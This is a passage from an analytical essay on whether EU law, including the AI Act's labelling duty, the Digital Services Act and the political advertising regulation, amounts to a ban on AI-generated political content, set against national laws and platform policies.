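Other laws might still prohibit labelled content. The European Commission states that complying with Article 50 doesn't show that a system or its output is lawful, and that a label should not affect whether content is judged illegal. A labelled video of a rival taking a bribe could still be defamatory under national law, infringe the rival's rights over their own image, or break data protection law. A court hearing a defamation claim might still consider a prominent label when deciding what viewers took the video to mean. Labelling also doesn't legalise content that the Act itself bans, such as non-consensual sexual deepfakes.

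### Whether campaigns disclose

Recent evidence on labelling comes from the United States, where the law is different. In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) studied 12,977 candidates for federal, state and local office between 2023 and 2025. They ran AI detectors on text from campaign websites, emails and X posts, and on images, nearly all of them from X. The detectors flagged 7.6% of 29,996 texts and 6.1% of 104,562 images. The researchers found only one statement on the websites that content was AI-made. They also manually checked 505 randomly chosen X posts with flagged images, and none carried a disclosure from the candidate or the platform.

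Some of the flagged images may have been genuine, which makes that result less damning. In a test on 340 images, half of them AI-generated, the image detector wrongly flagged 5.2% of the total, or about one in ten of the genuine images. At that rate, it would have flagged more campaign images than it did, so its false-alarm rate on the campaign material must have been lower, but false alarms could still make up a large share of the 505. The detector also missed about a third of the AI-generated images in the test, so campaigns may have used more AI-generated images than the study found.

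The candidates were not necessarily breaking the law, either. Nearly half of US states have laws on AI in elections, but these mostly cover "materially deceptive" content. Article 50 would not have required a label on everything the detectors flagged, since it exempts properly reviewed text and obviously unreal pictures. The study is therefore good evidence that American campaigns rarely disclose AI use voluntarily, but we can infer little from it about what European parties will do when the law requires disclosure.

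Gueorguieva and colleagues also found that, across all offices, candidates subject to state laws on AI content did not use measurably less AI than others. Federal candidates used slightly less, though the researchers caution that the laws may not be the reason. If labelling rules deterred campaigns from using AI at all, the difference would probably be clearer.

There doesn't appear to be a comparable count of European campaigns since Article 50 took effect, or a published decision against a party or candidate for a missing label. The French presidential election in spring 2027 will be an early large-scale test.

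## The argument that other rules amount to a ban in practice

Someone who accepts that the AI Act doesn't ban AI-generated political content could still argue that other rules and company policies keep most of it offline. The argument has some merit, because the largest platforms risk heavy fines if they neglect threats to elections, the European Commission has advised them to limit the spread of misleading AI content, and Google and Meta no longer carry political adverts in the EU. If a campaign can't pay to promote an AI-made video on those companies' platforms, and few people see it when it is shared as an unpaid post, the effect on the campaign may be similar to that of a ban.

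These rules don't seem to amount to a ban in practice. They would if they kept political content offline because AI had made it, or if together they left little AI-generated political content online, but neither seems to be true.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, sets duties for online platforms and search engines. Other EU laws and national law determine which content is illegal, and the DSA regulates how platforms respond to it. If a fake video defames a candidate under national law, the candidate can notify the platform, which must then decide what to do about it. The procedure is the same whether the video was made with AI or with actors.

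The DSA's definition of illegal content gives the claim some support. It covers any information that doesn't comply with EU law, whatever that law is about, so a deepfake without the label that Article 50 of the AI Act requires might count. But Recital 136 of the AI Act states that the labelling duty should not influence decisions on whether content is illegal. Recitals aren't binding on their own, so a court could still decide that an unlabelled deepfake is illegal content. Even then, a deepfake with the label would not be illegal on this ground.

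Very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, have extra duties under the Digital Services Act. Article 34(1)(c) requires them to assess every year whether their services have "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes", according to *EU Digital Services Act*, a briefing by the law firm Wiggin. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find. A platform that fails to do so can be fined up to 6% of its global annual turnover, according to Brussels Signal's *European Commission publishes disinformation guidelines for Big Tech* (2024); the maximum fine for a prohibited practice under the AI Act is not much higher.

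Article 35(1) lists eleven possible measures. The last, point (k), is to mark deepfakes prominently and give users an easy way to flag them. The wording isn't limited to AI, so a clip edited by hand can qualify. Point (k) does not mention removal, and marking is only one of the measures a platform may choose.

These duties bind the platforms, not the parties that post on them. They don't apply to a party's own website or to a small forum.

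### Labels, reach and removal

The best evidence for the claim is in the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024), which explain how to reduce risks to elections. The guidelines aren't binding, but according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, a platform that takes a different approach must show that its measures are equally effective. An official quoted in The Stack's *EU drops election guidelines on online giants, points to massive DSA fines* said that the duty behind the guidelines is legally binding.

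The Commission mainly recommends that platforms label deepfakes clearly and keep the label on when users share them. But it also wants platforms to consider limiting how far their recommender systems amplify "deceptive, false or misleading content generated by AI" during elections. For AI content that spreads falsehoods about the electoral process, such as invented irregularities, it suggests that platforms significantly reduce its reach under their terms of service. It mentions removal as one way for platforms to enforce their policies, and recommends rules against impersonating candidates and using deceptive manipulated media.

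A defender of the claim could fairly describe some of this as suppression. If a platform follows the advice and a party posts a fake video of its rival taking a bribe, few people may see the video even if it is labelled. However, the advice to limit reach applies only to deceptive, false or misleading content. The same list recommends making election disinformation less prominent whether or not AI produced it, for example when fact-checkers have found it false. Neither recommendation would normally affect the reach of the wind-farm picture or the dragon.

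The Commission is now revising the guidelines and consulted on a draft from 10 to 23 November 2026. Its *Targeted consultation on the draft revised election guidelines* summarises the proposals on AI-generated content as clear labels that stay on when users share a deepfake, and fast removal of *illegal* deepfakes of candidates. The Commission presents these as new safeguards, although the 2024 guidelines already recommend labels that remain after sharing. It says the draft makes "no suggestion or request to delete lawful content".

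The summary's point on AI content doesn't include demotion. The proposals for recommender systems are about manipulation. They say platforms should spot suspicious trends before they go viral, test their algorithms before every national election, and record any changes to those algorithms in the six months before a vote. These measures could still reduce the reach of a deepfake pushed by a network of fake accounts, but they would do the same to a genuine photograph promoted the same way.

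The European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together the national regulators, expected the Commission to adopt the revised guidelines before the end of the year. In early December, the Commission had still not adopted them.

### What stays online

AI-generated political content was not hard to find in Spain's general election of 29 November 2026, which suggests that platforms weren't enforcing a ban in practice. The fact-checking alliance Comprobado found AI-generated videos and fake polls targeting candidates on all sides, according to EU DisinfoLab's disinformation newsletter, *Disinfo Update* (2026). Spain's national DSA regulator lacked the powers to press platforms to act. The newsletter doesn't give the number of AI videos or the size of their audience, so platforms may have removed or demoted some of them, but they clearly didn't keep them all offline.

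Even content that hardly anyone defends can stay online. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes, leaked celebrity pictures or candid images of women in public life. They linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to sexual deepfakes. Only eight of the 50, all women, had manipulated images of themselves live on a site. Another 22 appeared on pages that put a link to an AI "nudifier" tool beside their biography or portrait. The figure of 50 therefore overstates how many members had actual deepfakes online, but some deepfakes were still up several years after the DSA took effect.

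Shultz and colleagues blame this partly on the DSA's scope, because its strongest duties apply to the largest platforms, while most of the images are on small sites, often outside the EU. The DSA also sets no fixed deadline for removal, whereas the United States and the United Kingdom now require platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours. A campaign could post a fake bribe video on similar small sites, but it would reach far fewer voters there than on a large platform.

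### The political advertising regulation

Regulation (EU) 2024/900, the political advertising regulation, has applied in full since 10 October 2025. It covers messages by or for political actors, unless they are purely private or commercial, and messages designed to influence a vote or a legislative process. It has four main rules:

- Every political advert must carry a label and a transparency notice, with details such as who paid, how much, and which election the advert concerns.
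- An online advertiser may use personal data to target people only if it collected the data from them and they explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. Profiling based on sensitive data, such as ethnicity or political opinions, is off limits.
- In the three months before an election or referendum, advertising services may not work for sponsors from outside the EU, apart from foreign residents who have the right to vote in it.
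- Anyone who uses personal data to target or deliver adverts online must disclose whether an AI system helped to do so.

The rule on foreign sponsors is a real ban, but it depends on who pays for the content, whether or not AI made it. In the three months before a Portuguese election, an American donor couldn't pay for a hand-drawn cartoon about the vote, while a Portuguese party could pay for an AI-generated one. Because the ban applies before elections, it would be easy to confuse with the one that people attribute to the AI Act.

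The fourth rule is the only one that mentions AI, and it concerns how an advert finds its audience. If a party buys a newspaper page for an AI-generated picture, the rule doesn't apply, though Article 50 may require a label. If the party pays to show a photograph online to people whom an AI system picked out, it must disclose the system even though no AI touched the photograph. (Under the AI Act, a system that picks the audience for a party's adverts is usually high-risk.)

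### Why the adverts disappeared

Most of these rules now matter less on the biggest platforms, because those platforms have stopped selling political adverts. Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop selling them in the EU before the regulation applied. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, followed on 6 October 2025. It blamed the regulation's "unworkable requirements" and legal uncertainty (*Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU*, 2025). Menčik (2026), in the Croatian newspaper report *Bruxelles želi potpunu transparentnost političkih oglasa, Meta i Google uzvraćaju povlačenjem*, calls it a paradox that political advertising faces stricter rules than ever while becoming almost invisible online.

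Campaigns have lost a considerable amount of online advertising. According to a blog post by Who Targets Me, a group that monitors political advertising, German parties and other political actors spent around €14 million on online adverts in the three months before the 2025 federal election (*The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU's political ad regulation*, 2026). The group put every party's digital spending in the 2026 Saxony-Anhalt state election at effectively zero.

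The withdrawal isn't complete. The Irish Times' *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* (2026) found politicians' adverts still running on Meta's platforms in September 2026. Meta rejects such adverts when it becomes aware of them. Who Targets Me counted a few hundred adverts mentioning German parties that Meta had missed over several months, but they reached few people and very few came from official campaigns.

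The EU didn't order Google or Meta to stop accepting political adverts, but the companies' explanation is plausible, and Who Targets Me also thinks they would probably have stayed if the regulation had been limited to transparency and checks on advertisers. A defender of the claim can therefore say that EU law contributed to the disappearance of most paid political content from two of the most important advertising platforms in Europe, but not that AI had anything to do with it, because Google and Meta reject political adverts whether a person or a chatbot wrote them.

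Meta's withdrawal still leaves candidates and everyone else free to publish and debate politics on its platforms, including with AI-generated pictures. The end of paid adverts may even increase AI content, since a party that can no longer pay to reach people needs many cheap posts in the hope that a few spread. This is speculative, but the change is at least as likely to increase AI content as to reduce it.

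There is no sign yet that Google or Meta will return. The European Commission met interested parties on 4 November 2026 to review early experience with the regulation and discuss how to make compliance easier, according to its *Implementation dialogue on the application of the Political Advertising Regulation* (2026). If the companies did return, their platforms would carry political adverts again, whether or not AI had made them.

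### Bans that are easy to mistake for the AI Act

Some organisations and countries forbid certain AI-generated political content, and news about them could give people the wrong idea about the AI Act. The Commission, the European Parliament and the Council of the EU bar their own press teams from using fully AI-generated images and video in official communications, according to The Decoder's *EU bars AI-generated content from official communications, according to Politico*. Staff may still use AI to improve real footage, for example its image quality. This internal rule doesn't bind political parties or national governments. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, for example, has posted a fake video of himself dancing.

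AI companies also restrict campaigning in their terms of use, which they revise often. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 banned political campaigning and lobbying, while Anthropic's policy of September 2025 allowed legitimate political discussion but not deceptive campaigning or the targeting of voters. A party that breaks these terms risks losing its account but does not risk a fine under the AI Act for doing so, and it can switch to another company or run an open model on its own computers. A campaign worker whose chatbot refuses to write a leaflet might still reasonably assume that the law forbids it.

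National law matters more, because it can make some deepfakes illegal even if the AI Act permits them. In 2025, Italy made it a crime to cause someone unjust harm by spreading AI-falsified images, video or audio of them without their consent, if the material could pass as genuine. The penalty is one to five years in prison. A fake video of a bribe could well qualify. Since 2024, it has been an offence in France to publish AI-generated images or speech of a person without their consent, unless it is obvious that AI made the content or the publisher says so. A clear label can therefore prevent a post from being this offence, though the post might still be defamatory.

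France also has an older law that comes closer to an election ban. Since 2018, judges have been able to order measures within 48 hours to stop false claims online in roughly the three months before a national election. Somebody must be spreading the claims deliberately, on a massive scale and by artificial or automated means, and the claims must be able to distort the vote. A deepfake spread by a network of bots could meet that test, but so could a false written rumour spread the same way, because the judge has to consider what the claim is and how it spreads, not whether AI produced it.

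South Korea and Texas have the kind of ban that people think the AI Act contains. South Korea amended its election law in December 2023 to ban realistic AI-generated audio, images and video from election campaigning in the 90 days before a vote, even with a label. Before that period, campaigns may use such content if they label it. Texas has had a narrower ban since 2019, which makes it a crime to create a deepfake video and publish it within 30 days of an election in order to injure a candidate or influence the result. Both laws set a period, name the type of content and forbid its publication, and the AI Act has no equivalent provision.

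### Whether platforms remove too much

Jordi Calvet-Bademunt, a researcher at The Future of Free Speech, urges lawmakers and the authorities that enforce the AI Act to promote transparency and AI literacy rather than ban political deepfakes outright. He argues that fear of AI in 2024 went beyond the evidence. The Alan Turing Institute found no significant evidence that AI had changed election results in the UK, France, the US or the EU. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University examined 78 cases of AI use in elections and found that half of the content wasn't deceptive. The deceptive half mostly reached people already inclined to believe it.

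This is decent evidence against a broad ban, but AI tools have become much better and cheaper since 2024, so it may have little bearing on the next elections. The argument is slightly odd as a request to the AI Act's enforcers, because they have no general power to ban political deepfakes. They could act only in particular cases, such as when a system meets all the conditions of the ban on manipulation.

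The free-expression worry applies more directly to the DSA. A platform that leaves a harmful deepfake up risks bad publicity and perhaps a fine, but wrongly removing a lawful video usually annoys only one user. When moderators can't quickly tell whether a clip of a minister slurring a speech is satire, deception or a genuine recording, removal may look like the safe choice. A cautious platform could therefore remove lawful political content even though no rule requires it to. This is probably the most plausible version of the argument that other rules amount to a ban in practice.

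The reply is that the DSA also requires platforms to protect freedom of expression. According to the European Commission's *Commission invites views on draft revised election guidelines under Digital Services Act*, Article 35 requires platforms to reduce risks to elections while safeguarding freedom of expression. Article 34 includes harm to freedom of expression among the risks they must assess. Under the 2024 guidelines, platforms should pay particular attention to political expression, parody and satire when they deal with lawful but harmful AI content. They should assess the effect on fundamental rights when they decide which deceptive AI content to remove, and should be able to show that their moderation doesn't favour some candidates over others. Platforms must also give users reasons for removing their posts, and users can complain.

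These safeguards should limit mistakes, but they work slowly compared with a campaign. If a platform removes a party's lawful satirical clip five days before the vote and restores it two weeks later, the party's complaint has succeeded too late for the clip to be useful. The party has a real grievance against the platform's judgment or the DSA's incentives, but not against the AI Act, which would have required at most a discreet caption.
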